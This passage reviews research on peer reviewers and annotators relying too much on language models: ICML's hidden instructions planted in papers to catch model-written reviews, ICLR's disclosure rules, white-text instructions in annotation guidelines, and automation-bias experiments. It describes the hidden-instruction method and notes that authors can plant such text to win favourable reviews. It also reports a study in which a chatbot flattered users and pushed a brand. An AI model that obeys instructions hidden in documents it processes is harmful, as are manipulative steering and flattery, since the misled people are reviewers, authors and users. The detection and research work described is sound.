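Rao, Kumar and colleagues had developed the method in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025) and found no false positives in more than ten thousand reviews. One of their hidden instructions, which asked for a made-up citation, worked in 98.6% of model-written reviews, and over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another model paraphrased them. The method did less well in ICML's own trials shortly before the submission deadline, where most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

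The organizers found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. They deleted those reviews and expelled 51 reviewers who had failed the test on more than half of their papers. Of the 506, 398 were "reciprocal" reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted papers. The organizers rejected 497 papers belonging to these 398 people, even if their co-authors had followed the rules. ICML accepted about 27% of all submissions, so if the rejected papers were typical, around 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted.

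### How many reviewers broke the ban

The 795 flagged reviews make up 1.5% of the 53,000 that the ban covered. Agarwal and colleagues describe them as about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews by people who were allowed to use a model.

The ban applied to roughly 11,000 reviewers, and the 506 who failed the test were between 4% and 5% of them. That is higher than the share of reviews that failed, because each reviewer wrote about five reviews and those who failed did so on an average of 1.6.

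Even these figures are lower bounds. The test misses a reviewer who uploads a paper, reads the chatbot's criticisms and puts them in her own words, because her review won't contain the phrases. It also misses someone who writes a review and pastes only that text into the chatbot for polishing, because the chatbot never receives the PDF. The test was publicly known for almost the whole review period, so reviewers who knew of it could delete the phrases or remove the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have caught only the most careless users.

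Reviews under the permissive policy give some idea of how much the test missed. It flagged only 2.9% of them, but in an anonymous survey that Kim and colleagues ran after the conference, 91.5% of reviewers under that policy said they had used a model.

In the same survey, 165 of the 732 reviewers who reported being under the ban admitted using a model. The true share may well be higher. The survey left out everyone the organizers had caught, and respondents seem to have been unusually conscientious, since 41% said they had received ICML's Gold award for reviewing, compared with 25% of all reviewers. Another 124 respondents said they didn't know which policy had applied to them, and some may have said this to avoid admitting they had broken the ban.

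Kim and colleagues also ran some of the reviews through Pangram, a commercial text classifier. It labeled just under half of a sample written under the ban as fully human.

| What counts as a breach | Share under the ban |
| --- | --- |
| A review with both hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews |
| At least one such review | 4–5% of reviewers |
| Admitting model use in the survey | 22.5% of reviewers |
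| A review that Pangram didn't judge fully human | 52% of sampled reviews |

False alarms alone could explain the gap between the last two figures only if Pangram misjudged about 38% of human-written reviews. Some false alarms are likely, since the ban allowed grammar checkers, some of which may now rewrite whole sentences. The sample also came from reviewers willing to work under either policy. Among those who had asked for the ban, Pangram judged 59% of reviews to be human-written. Still, the true breach rate is probably closer to the survey's figure than to the 4–5% that the hidden phrases revealed, and it may be higher than the survey's figure.

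### What the ban changed

ICML can measure the effect of its rule better than most institutions can, because the organizers randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy. They assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy, all of whom had agreed to either policy and were reviewing papers that allowed either. Pangram classified 48.2% of sampled reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy.

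The ban therefore lowered the share of reviews with signs of AI text from 64.6% to 51.8%, or by about a fifth. If Pangram wrongly flags 20% of human reviews under both policies and misses no AI text, the true reduction is nearly 30%. In the 2023 summarizing trial by Veselovsky and colleagues, a direct request of a few sentences lowered estimated use by about a quarter, so a ban that reviewers could lose a paper for breaking seems to have had roughly the same effect. The comparison is loose because the trial compared a request with no request, while ICML compared a ban with limited permission. A text classifier also can't detect whether reviewers stopped asking a model to explain the paper.

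The survey shows a much larger difference, with 22.5% of reviewers under the ban reporting model use against 91.5% under the permissive policy. Much of this comes from people choosing the policy that suited them. But choice can't be the whole explanation, because Pangram also found a smaller gap between people who got the policy they wanted. It judged 59% of reviews to be human among those who had asked for the ban and 29% among those who had asked for permission. Some reviewers under the ban probably used a model and didn't say so, as workers did in the summarizing trial. (Others may have used one in ways that leave no trace in the text.)

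The rule did restrain some people, by their own account. Of the reviewers who used no model and explained why, 62% mentioned the policy.

The ban made almost no difference to acceptance rates. The organizers had randomly switched 1,686 papers from the permissive policy to the ban, and 27.0% of these were accepted, against 26.5% of the rest. Reviews under the permissive policy were 7% longer, and the senior researchers who oversaw the process rated them slightly better, but about half of that advantage disappeared when Kim and colleagues adjusted for length. When they compared reviews of the same paper by reviewers randomly assigned to the two policies, the scores differed by 0.002 points on a six-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.07), and the quality ratings didn't differ either.

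Using a model could still affect a reviewer's score. The ban changed how Pangram classified only about 13 in every 100 reviews. If model use in those 13 had moved each score by half a point, the average would have moved by just 0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065, which is within the confidence interval. Average scores are also a poor measure of whether reviewers judge papers independently. Three reviewers who consult the same model may all overlook the same flaw and still give the paper the score it would have got anyway.

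Reviewers often broke the permissive policy too. In the survey, 36.5% of those under it reported at least one prohibited use, such as brainstorming feedback (24%), drafting part of the review (16%) or identifying strengths and weaknesses (15%). Many blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. The policy was hard to follow. Reviewers could ask a model clarifying questions about a paper but not ask for a summary, and the policy didn't mention using a model to check the mathematics, which 41% did. One reviewer admitted being "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment".

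A ban on AI use, even a widely broken one, may keep reviewers' judgment more independent than a limited permission does. Of the surveyed reviewers under the ban, 22.5% reported using a model at all, so at most that share reported delegating any judgment to one. But the reviewers under the two policies differed, and those under the ban had more reason not to report their use.

### Disclosure and responsibility for the result

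While ICML's rules concern how reviewers work, another large conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), relied more on disclosure and the quality of the finished review. For 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use models but required them to disclose it and held them responsible for everything they submitted. Reviewers could have their own papers rejected for hiding model use, submitting false statements a model had made up, or breaking confidentiality by giving a model an unpublished paper.

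Requiring disclosure doesn't prevent overreliance, because a reviewer who copies a chatbot's criticisms and says so has complied with the requirement. Disclosure can help whoever decides on the paper to give the review less weight, but only if reviewers are honest, and many people who use models don't admit to using them even in anonymous surveys.

In November 2025, after complaints about reviews that seemed machine-written, ICLR announced how it would enforce the policy. Detection software would only flag suspicious reviews, and the senior researchers overseeing the process would then check them for false claims or invented references. This protects reviewers who merely polished their English from a detector's mistakes. But a reviewer who submits a competent machine-written review without disclosing it faces little risk, so the enforcement does much more to keep reviews accurate than to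 make reviewers judge papers themselves.

ICLR also treated it as misconduct for authors to hide instructions in a paper asking a model for a positive review. If such an instruction worked, ICLR would hold both the author and the reviewer responsible. Authors can manipulate reviewers who paste a model's output with the same kind of hidden instructions that ICML used to catch those reviewers. For its 2027 conference, ICLR has tightened disclosure by requiring authors to include a section on AI use in their papers.

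Lawyers have a similar responsibility for the result. They had to verify the cases they cite long before chatbots existed, so a filing that cites an invented case breaches that duty whether a person or a model invented it. A judge can establish the breach by checking whether the case exists, without proving that the lawyer used a model. A model's wrong summary of a real case is harder to catch, because somebody has to read the case.

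Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A regulator could check whether a hospital's radiologists have instructions that explain the bias. But awareness hasn't been shown to change behavior, and a radiologist who knows about the bias can still accept a wrong marking on a scan. A requirement based on results would set a limit on undercorrection, tested with planted errors.

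### A ban in annotation guidelines

Researchers who buy annotations have also begun to combine bans with hidden instructions. For *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans, using another copy of the model to grade them. They then hired 25 machine-learning experts to judge whether the plans had improved. If the experts had asked a chatbot, the researchers would have been checking one model's opinion against another's.

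During a pilot, the team caught one annotator using a model. They added a warning to the guidelines, saying that the team had studied models' biases on this task, would "easily find out" if anyone used one, and would have to remove the annotations. They also hid instructions for models in white text, which a person wouldn't notice but would copy along with the rest of the task. One instruction was to include the phrase "light-weight to create" in the justification. Others were to prefer plan A on certain criteria, and sometimes to give a grading criterion the lowest rating. The team also told the annotation service to enforce a strict ban on using models.

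Every annotator got the same phrase, so an error rate can't be calculated as it was at ICML, although few people would write "light-weight to create" by accident. The instruction to prefer plan A has a more serious drawback. If an annotator uses a model and escapes detection, the hidden line makes her answers worse than the model's would have been without it. If the order of the plans was random, such answers would favor the improved model half the time. The experts preferred its plans in 70% of cases, so if a tenth of the annotations had followed the hidden line, the true figure would be about 72%.

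Some indirect evidence suggests that most of the experts did their own work. They also checked whether each plan met a list of requirements, and Goel and colleagues compared their answers with those of three leading models. When the experts judged that a plan met a requirement, the models' answers matched theirs only 22% to 49% of the time. If many experts had pasted the task into a similar model, the answers would probably have matched more often.

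### Rule, detection and penalty

A ban can work because people respect it, because they think they might be caught, or because they fear the punishment. ICML's organizers randomly assigned reviewers to a policy, but everyone under the ban faced the same test and the same threat of punishment, so the experiment measured only the combined effect. ICLR's policy, lawyers' duty to check citations and Article 14 each apply at once to everyone they cover, and Goel and colleagues gave all their annotators the revised guidelines, so these cases have no control group.

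ICML's test was very likely to catch a reviewer who pasted a chatbot's review without knowing about the hidden phrases, and almost certain to miss one who wrote a draft and had a chatbot polish it. A reviewer who understood this and cared only about punishment would have stopped pasting but kept using a chatbot to polish drafts. Detection may therefore have changed how reviewers used models more than whether they used them. Any reviewers who gave up uses the test couldn't catch either respected the rule or overestimated the test.

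A written rule alone often doesn't stop people from using AI in ways it prohibits. Kim and colleagues cite a survey of 48,340 people in which roughly half of employees said they had used AI in ways that violated their organization's policy. The survey doesn't measure how many more would have done so without a policy.

The penalty's effect is the hardest part to assess. The 398 flagged reviewers who were reciprocal reviewers had papers rejected, while the other 108 did not. If the threat of rejection deterred people, breaches should have been less common among reviewers with a paper at stake. The organizers could compare the two groups, although reviewers who volunteer probably differ from those who have to review. A better test would put everyone under the same ban, tell a random half about the detection method, and separately vary the punishment. Kuruvila, Naidu and Song are running a trial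 with online workers that will at least vary the sanctions.

The 497 rejections may make reviewers more afraid of breaking the next ban, since they now know that the organizers will enforce it. But they also know where to look for the hidden text. Several reviewers in the survey praised the test but called it "already obsolete", because both people and newer models can get around it.

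## Training and warnings

Bans and penalties target people who might use a model when they shouldn't. An annotator or doctor whose employer supplies the suggestions has a different problem, which is to notice the wrong ones. Employers usually turn to training, but that word covers four quite different things:

- telling people that the AI makes mistakes, or that people tend to accept its mistakes
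- teaching them how to use the tool, including when to check it
- letting them experience its failures during practice
- teaching them the task itself, so that they can judge an answer without the tool

An employer that has done any of these can truthfully say it has trained its staff. But annotators who already know that the AI makes mistakes gain little from being told again, and a reminder to check is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the accounting rules.

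### Telling people that the system errs

Some of the most detailed evidence predates language models by decades. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on several experiments, Skitka describes students working at a simplified cockpit display. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map or a gauge went into the red. In one experiment, half of the 80 students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong or fail to announce an event, and that the gauges and the map were always right.

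Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong directive six times. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. They still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without the aid.

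The students estimated that the aid's directives were right 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so overrating the aid doesn't explain why they followed the wrong ones. Nobody had misled them about its accuracy, unlike the participants in the experiments by Rastogi and colleagues that Collins criticized. Their best excuse is that looking at a gauge took attention away from the joystick.

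Skitka then tested whether different instructions would help. This experiment had 144 students, who formed 48 crews of two and 48 crews of one. All of them learned that the aid was fallible, but what they heard about checking it varied:

| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 |
| --- | --- |
| You can check the aid against the gauges and the map | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
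| You must check every directive, because people tend to rely on such aids too much | 2.59 |

The last group also learned about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. Its members followed a third fewer wrong directives than students who were told only that they could check the directives.

Skitka reports that this group did better than both of the others, but the evidence that it beat the "must check" group looks weak. If each group had 32 crews, the standard deviations in the report imply a difference of 0.72 errors, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 1.7. Crews who were taught about bias and ordered to check clearly did better than crews who were only permitted to check, but it is uncertain how much the lesson added to the order.

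Even the students who had the lesson followed 43% of the wrong directives, and none of the instructions reduced errors of omission, which averaged 1.85 out of six. One likely reason is that people can check a wrong directive when it appears, but they have to notice an event the aid doesn't announce without a cue, by watching the gauges while they steer. Similarly, a lesson about bias might make a radiologist look harder at the suspicious spots her software marks without making her search the rest of the scan.

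Skitka reports only the students' errors in this experiment, so we also don't know whether the lesson led them to ignore more of the correct directives.

### Warnings about a language model

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for much the same awareness of automation bias that Skitka's lesson taught. In *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025) tried to make analysts aware of anchoring with a written warning. The six analysts read school improvement plans, in which Missouri principals describe their goals and the data they will use to measure progress. They first agreed on a list of 13 topics, such as attendance and curriculum, then marked which topics appeared in each passage of 12 new plans. They did some plans unaided, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and a prominent warning. The warning explained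 anchoring, mentioned that the researchers had found evidence of it among annotators, and ended with "We ask you to be extra critical while annotating these documents."

| | Unaided | Suggestions | Suggestions and warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The suggestions raised agreement with the model by 19 points, and the warning reduced that increase by only two points. Analysts also worked fastest after reading the warning to be extra critical, which suggests they weren't reading more carefully. But the speed may simply reflect practice, because every analyst did the plans with the warning last.

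An earlier stage of the experiment also gave no sign that the warning worked. Before agreeing on the 13 topics, the analysts drew up their own lists in pairs. The pair who saw the model's list with a warning listed 11 topics, 7 of which overlapped with the model's. The pair who saw it without a warning listed 8, of which 3 overlapped.

Akter and colleagues conclude that simple warnings don't overcome anchoring. They may be right, but with so few analysts the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. They also measured agreement within pairs of analysts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the warning, agreement rose from 0.72 to 0.79 in one pair and fell from 0.69 to 0.59 in the other.

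As in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment, some of the extra agreement may have come from better labeling, so even a perfect warning might not have brought agreement back to 55%. It is unclear how far agreement should have fallen, because the only ground truth was the analysts' own unaided labels.

Akter and colleagues also found that analysts used each topic about equally often with and without suggestions, and took this as a sign that the analysts weren't relying on the model significantly more. Equal frequency doesn't show this, because two analysts can use "attendance" equally often and attach it to different passages. The test was also weak. Unaided analysts found academic assessments in about 20% of passages, and the estimated effect of suggestions on that topic has a margin of error of about 13 points either way.

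### Telling writers about the assistant's values

A warning can also describe a tool's slant. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) recruited 149 people in India and the United States to write two short pieces each, on subjects such as a favorite food or a request for leave. As participants typed, GPT-4o suggested sentence completions of up to ten words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

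Some participants first saw bar charts of "the AI's values", which the researchers made by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international poll on topics such as the importance of family and religion. In the group that saw the charts without first answering the questions themselves, the AI contributed 23.8% of the finished text, compared with 36.4% in the group that never saw them. The share was 36% rather than 51% among Indian participants, and 11% rather than 22% among Americans. The researchers also read the essays and found more personal stories in the chart-only group, such as one about a cornbread recipe.

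The charts may be only part of the reason for this reduction. The group with the big reduction wrote before answering the 15 questions, while the group that never saw the charts wrote afterwards, so the first group may have relied less on the AI partly because they were fresher. A third group gives a fairer comparison, because they also answered the questions before writing but saw the charts in between. The AI's share in that group was 41% for Indian participants and 20% for Americans, which is lower than in the group without charts, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

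The main result is less certain than it appears. Gao and colleagues treated each person's two essays as independent, which gave them 158 observations from 79 people. If each person relied on the AI to the same extent in both essays, the p-value would be about 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.0167 that the researchers had set to allow for three comparisons.

A fourth group saw the AI's values next to their own. The researchers expected this to reduce reliance the most, but found no sign that it worked better than the plain charts. The two groups that answered the questions before seeing the charts also wrote essays that were more alike than those by people who saw no charts. The effect on originality therefore seems to depend on details that have little to do with the warning.

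Most of the sentence completions were neutral towards the values in the charts. If the charts reduced reliance, they therefore did so mainly by making people less willing to accept any completion, rather than by helping them spot the slanted ones. That is good enough for an employer who wants independent work, as Gao and colleagues did when they told participants that the aim was to collect personal stories. An employer who wants correct labels has to be more careful, because reluctant annotators may also reject correct suggestions. Suppose a warning makes annotators correct 20 more of every 100 wrong suggestions, but also wrongly change 3 more of every 100 right ones. The warning then improves the labels overall only if the model is wrong more than about 13% of the time.

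### Teaching people how to use the tool

Much of the advice on using an AI tool is simply to check its answers. In Skitka's experiment, telling students to check the directives without teaching them about bias lowered the number of wrong directives they followed from 3.84 to 3.31, a difference that could well be due to chance. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" next to every directive, which didn't reduce their errors. Because the label appeared next to both right and wrong directives, it couldn't show students which ones needed attention, and they may soon have stopped noticing it.

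Employers can also make a second person responsible for checking. If one student misses 31% of the unannounced events and a partner watches just as closely but independently, both should miss the same event only about 10% of the time (0.31²). That would reduce missed events from about 1.9 to 0.6, which should have been easy to detect with 48 crews of each kind, but Skitka found no significant difference between pairs and people working alone. However, the partners also had to solve 75 multiplication problems, to imitate a co-pilot's other duties, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so the result applies best to a busy second reviewer. Skitka et al. later published this comparison in *Automation bias and errors* (2000). A parallel simulation with crews of professional pilots also found automation bias, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

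Holding people accountable for their work has had equally disappointing results in the cockpit. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Telling some of the pilots that they would be accountable for aspects of their performance had no significant effect. In a post hoc analysis, the researchers did find a difference between pilots who said they felt accountable and those who didn't, regardless of what they had been told. But pilots who feel accountable may be more conscientious in general, so this doesn't show that telling people they are accountable would produce the same behavior. The instruction may also have had little effect because professional pilots already felt responsible for the flight.

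Language models pose a further difficulty because they can be excellent for one task and misleading for the next. In 2023, researchers from Harvard Business School gave 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group two types of task and let some of them use GPT-4. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that on product development, which suited the model, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it. On a client's business problem that the model handled badly, they were 19% less likely to reach the right answer.

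A lesson in writing better prompts would help with the product ideas. For the business problem, the consultants needed to recognize that the model gets this kind of question wrong, and they couldn't learn that from a fluent answer. A lesson full of impressive examples might do harm by making people more willing to hand such questions to the model. Training therefore has to cover where the tool fails, ideally with examples from people's own jobs.

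Gao and colleagues offer a little evidence that knowledge of an AI's limits matters more than familiarity with it. They asked participants how well they could recognize AI, how often they used it, and how well they understood its shortcomings. Among the people who saw the charts, the AI's share of the text was about five percentage points lower for each extra point on the seven-point scale for understanding shortcomings. Neither of the other two scores was reliably linked to reliance. These results are correlations, however. People who dislike AI writing may both know more about its faults and use less of it, so a course that raised everyone's score wouldn't necessarily change how they write.

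### Letting people see it fail

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether seeing an automated system fail affects people differently from only hearing that it can. They had 24 engineering students (one of whom they later excluded) run a simulated spacecraft life-support system, which controlled conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature. From time to time, a valve leaked or a sensor broke. An automated aid raised an alarm, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid at any time by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and a graph of recent readings, each of which then stayed visible for ten seconds.

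The students spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand. In a second session they practiced with the aid, and the researchers warned all of them that it might fail and told them to cross-check it. The aid worked perfectly on all ten practice faults for half of the students, but raised no alarm for two of the ten for the other half. The students in this second group had to record every fault they noticed, and an experimenter then told them how well they had done.

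The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth or thirteenth fault, and it misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and practiced with missed alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks per minute when no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |

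The percentages for the first missed alarm correspond to about 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11. The groups are tiny, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. All the students had received the same warning, so the practice must have had an effect beyond the warning's.

By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned did almost as well as the others. They seem to have learned from one real failure during the test what the others had learned in practice. Training of this kind therefore matters most where the first failure would do serious harm or go unnoticed. An annotator who accepts a wrong label usually never finds out, so she may review thousands of items without learning the same lesson.

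The practice did nothing about the wrong diagnosis. About 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups, and both groups had looked up about 60% of the readings they needed to verify the earlier diagnoses. Students who had seen the alarm fail watched for missing alarms and went on trusting the diagnoses. (With so few students, the experiment could have missed a modest effect on the wrong diagnosis, and it included only one.)

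Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, from 2006, with the opposite arrangement, in which the aid gave false diagnoses during practice. Students who had experienced these failures checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that failures might occur, but they did not watch more closely when no alarm was on. People in both experiments seem to have learned about the specific failure they had seen, not that the system as a whole was unreliable.

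When annotators are trained with planted errors, a practice batch full of garbled digits may teach them to look for garbled digits. Beck and colleagues' annotators already caught most of those but missed most violations of the accounting rules, so a useful practice batch would concentrate on the rules. For a tool that marks spots on a scan, the batch would need to include both harmless spots that the tool marked and tumors that it didn't.

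Feedback probably also matters. The students in the spacecraft simulation received it. Beck and colleagues' annotators received none, and they learned nothing measurable from the three wrong figures they saw at the start. Feedback on every item is impractical in ordinary work, but it can be given on a practice batch, which needs only a few dozen items with known answers.

The training and the test in the spacecraft simulation took place in the same session, so nobody knows whether the extra vigilance would have lasted a month. The aid also failed on roughly one fault in five in both practice and the test. If annotators practice on a batch in which a fifth of the suggestions are wrong and then work with a model that errs once in a hundred items, they may reject good suggestions at first and later stop checking altogether.

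Parasuraman and Manzey considered results like these in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. It concludes that automation bias affects novices and experts, individuals and teams, and that it "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is literally true of these experiments, since no group stopped making errors, but training did reduce some kinds of error. Skitka's lesson reduced errors of commission by a third, and practice with missed alarms reduced the first errors of omission by three-quarters. Neither had much effect on the other kind of error.

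### Teaching the task itself

A person who checks a suggestion still has to understand what she finds. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the spacecraft simulation, about a fifth had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. That was three or four students, and only six in the whole experiment rejected the diagnosis, so at most about two-thirds of those who checked everything caught the error. Training that only made people check more would not have prevented the remaining errors.

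Skill at the task isn't enough either. The students in Skitka's cockpit followed most of the wrong directives because they didn't check the gauges, though anyone could see whether a gauge was in the red. Some of the engineering students did look but didn't understand what they saw. The remedy depends on which problem is more common in a given job. Logs can help distinguish the two, as they did in the spacecraft simulation, if the tool records which documents or readings a reviewer opened before accepting a suggestion.

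Evidence from professionals supports the same conclusion, but less directly. In the breast-imaging simulation by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, wrong risk estimates badly misled residents in the earlier years of training but hardly affected those in their last years. Fully trained doctors can still rely too much on AI, however. In *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, van Zyl (2026) cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed significant automation bias when a language model gave them wrong diagnostic advice.

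None of these researchers randomly assigned people to learn more about the task. Senior residents differ from junior ones in age and confidence as well as knowledge, and more of the weaker doctors in their cohort have dropped out. The emissions task would suit a randomized test in which one group of annotators spends an hour on the accounting rules, another spends an hour on how and why language models make mistakes, and a third does a practice batch with feedback. All three groups would then review the same tables, with enough right suggestions among the wrong ones to show whether any group had merely become more suspicious. The lesson on the rules should help most with rule violations, and it should also stop people from rejecting figures that only look wrong, as most annotators did with BlackBerry's.

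Teaching the task may become harder once the tool is part of everyday work. Van Zyl worries that trainee psychologists who start from an AI's diagnosis will never learn to form their own, and so won't develop the judgment needed to supervise the AI. Van Zyl is extrapolating from medicine, not reporting a finding about psychologists. If this is right, beginners should practice without suggestions before they review any. The engineering students did so for four hours, which was evidently not enough for most of them to recognize a wrong diagnosis.

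## Changing when the suggestion appears and what acceptance costs

Besides training annotators, an employer can change the interface they use. It can hide the suggestion until the annotator has given her own answer, so that an independent answer exists even if she then accepts the suggestion. It can also make wrong suggestions easier to detect, so that a check takes seconds instead of minutes. Neither change depends on annotators remembering what they were taught about bias.

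### Answering before the suggestion appears

In Lyberg's independent verification, the second clerk did not see the first clerk's code. An answer-first protocol similarly withholds a model's suggestion until the person has made their own judgment. In the study by Mahinpei and colleagues, teaching assistants saw the draft comment only after they had graded the answer.

*WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes a version used at the language-learning company Duolingo. The company wants the characters in its app to say things that suit them, so annotators mark short sentences for nine traits the speaker might have, such as being an adult, a parent or a vegetarian. For example, "My wife is smart" suggests an adult. One trained annotator per language labels the sentences without seeing a model's answers. A senior expert then audits a random sample and reviews some of the sentences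 where the model and the annotator disagree. If a case remains ambiguous, the annotator's label stands unless there is clear evidence against it.

Looking at the model's answers after labelling can reveal oversights. When annotators labelled the company's older data in large batches, the labels they applied were nearly always right, but for most traits they missed many of the sentences that deserved the label, often around half. The model caught some of these, including an Italian sentence that means "This doesn't look vegetarian!" The figure of one half is too high, because the researchers deliberately picked sentences on which the model disagreed with the old labels, and had revised the guidelines since those labels were made.

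Reviewing disagreements also biases the final labels toward the model's. Every label is a yes or a no, so whenever the expert overturns an annotator in a disagreement, the new label matches the model's. Suppose the annotator and the model disagree on 100 of 1,000 sentences, and the expert rightly sides with the model on 40. This improves the labels and raises agreement with the model from 90% to 94%. But if the annotator and the model made the same mistake on another 30 sentences, only the random audit can find it. A model tested against the final labels is marked correct on the 40 corrections and the 30 shared mistakes. To avoid this, a project can review agreements at the same rate as disagreements, or keep the first labels and test the model on those as well.

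A model also had some influence on the first labels at Duolingo. GPT-4o had summarized what sample sentences with each label had in common, and experts used its summaries when they rewrote the guidelines. An annotator who follows such guidelines hasn't seen the model's label for any sentence, but she may have adopted some of its criteria for "adult".

### Showing the model's reasoning without its label

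A project that wants annotators to benefit from the model can let them revise their first answers. *ReasonScaffold* (Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava, 2026) tested a cautious version of this. Four annotators labeled 500 remarks from conversations as positive, negative or neutral, and as expressing an opinion or not, without knowing there would be a second round. In the second round, they saw a model's step-by-step analysis of each remark, with examples of each category, but not the model's label. They were told to change an answer only if the analysis pointed out something they had missed or clarified a borderline case.

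The annotators revised only 0.74% of their sentiment labels and 1.05% of their opinion labels. Agreement still rose, with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement) going from 0.76 to 0.98 for sentiment and from 0.73 to 0.85 for opinions. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava infer that the annotators used the analysis selectively. They consider anchoring hard to reconcile with revisions that were rare and went in both directions.

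It seems odd that so few revisions could raise agreement so much. Kappa's definition explains it:

share of items in disagreement = (1 − kappa) × (1 − chance agreement)

1. For sentiment, the first factor fell from 0.24 to 0.02, so disagreement fell by 0.22 × (1 − chance agreement).
2. If each of two annotators revises 0.74% of her labels, they can settle disagreements on at most 1.48% of the remarks.
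3. So (1 − chance agreement) can't be much more than 0.0148 / 0.22, or about 0.07. Chance agreement was therefore about 93% or higher, which requires that at least 93% of the remarks got the same label.
4. Two annotators then disagreed on at most about 0.24 × 0.07 = 1.7% of the remarks to begin with, or roughly eight out of 500.

The revision rate was low mainly because there was little to revise. Among the few remarks in doubt, the analysis settled nearly all the disagreements. It may have clarified the remarks, or the annotators may all have followed the same argument, and an analysis can make its label obvious without naming it. Without ground truth, there is no way to tell which happened. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava acknowledge that the analysis may have given the annotators a shared bias.

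Some of the agreement might also have come from taking a second look at the answers. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), people revised their own answers or another person's, and agreement rose on all three tasks, from 0.819 to 0.892 on one involving movie ratings. A group that reconsidered its answers without seeing the model's analysis would have shown how much the analysis added.

Revision rates can be far higher when people write their own labels. In *When Models Disagree* (2026), one annotator summarized the main point of each of 40 public comments on a policy proposal, then saw what four language models had written. The annotator changed 21 of the 40 summaries. Twelve of the new summaries matched a model's reading, and nine gave readings that no model had offered. One person's work can't establish a typical rate, but those nine show that a change made after seeing a model's answer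 isn't always a move toward that answer.

The first answers remain independent of the model whatever happens in the second round, so a project can use the revised labels in its database and the first ones to test models or study how people disagree. This works best if annotators finish a whole batch before they see any of the model's output, as they did in *ReasonScaffold*. If they see the model's answer after each item, they will gradually learn how it labels, and their later "first" answers may become more like the model's.

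### Steps that make people think first

Answering first is also a form of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a required "time-out" before a diagnosis interrupts a routine judgment. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is the best-known test of it with AI advice. As *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) recounts, steps such as withholding information or having people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's answer reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. However, the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating, complex or cumbersome (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026).

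Ghosh and colleagues looked for a gentler version suited to longer work. Their 214 participants did writing tasks, such as analyzing a set of product reviews, with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, one group answered short questions about the assumptions behind the plan. A second group worked out what would change if one of the plan's main steps were different. A third group did both, and a control group did neither.

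The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the task feel more demanding. Doing both exercises seemed ineffective or even harmful. Users still thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, so an employer who chose by asking staff would have picked the weaker exercise. Looking for assumptions may work better because it can reveal a specific error, while imagining a different plan may not reveal anything wrong with this one. For example, if a plan wrongly assumes that every review is about the same product, the reader can look for that error in the draft.

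Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a study in which 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three other forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in that study, most markedly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also ran an experiment with 150 people who planned a trip and researched a presentation with a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes flattered them or favored a brand to steer their choices. People followed its slanted recommendations 71.7% of the time without help, and 53.7% of the time when a separate program warned them as the manipulation occurred. When they also had to type a response to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not reliably different from either other rate. Explaining the tricks in advance didn't significantly reduce compliance, whether or not people had to respond.

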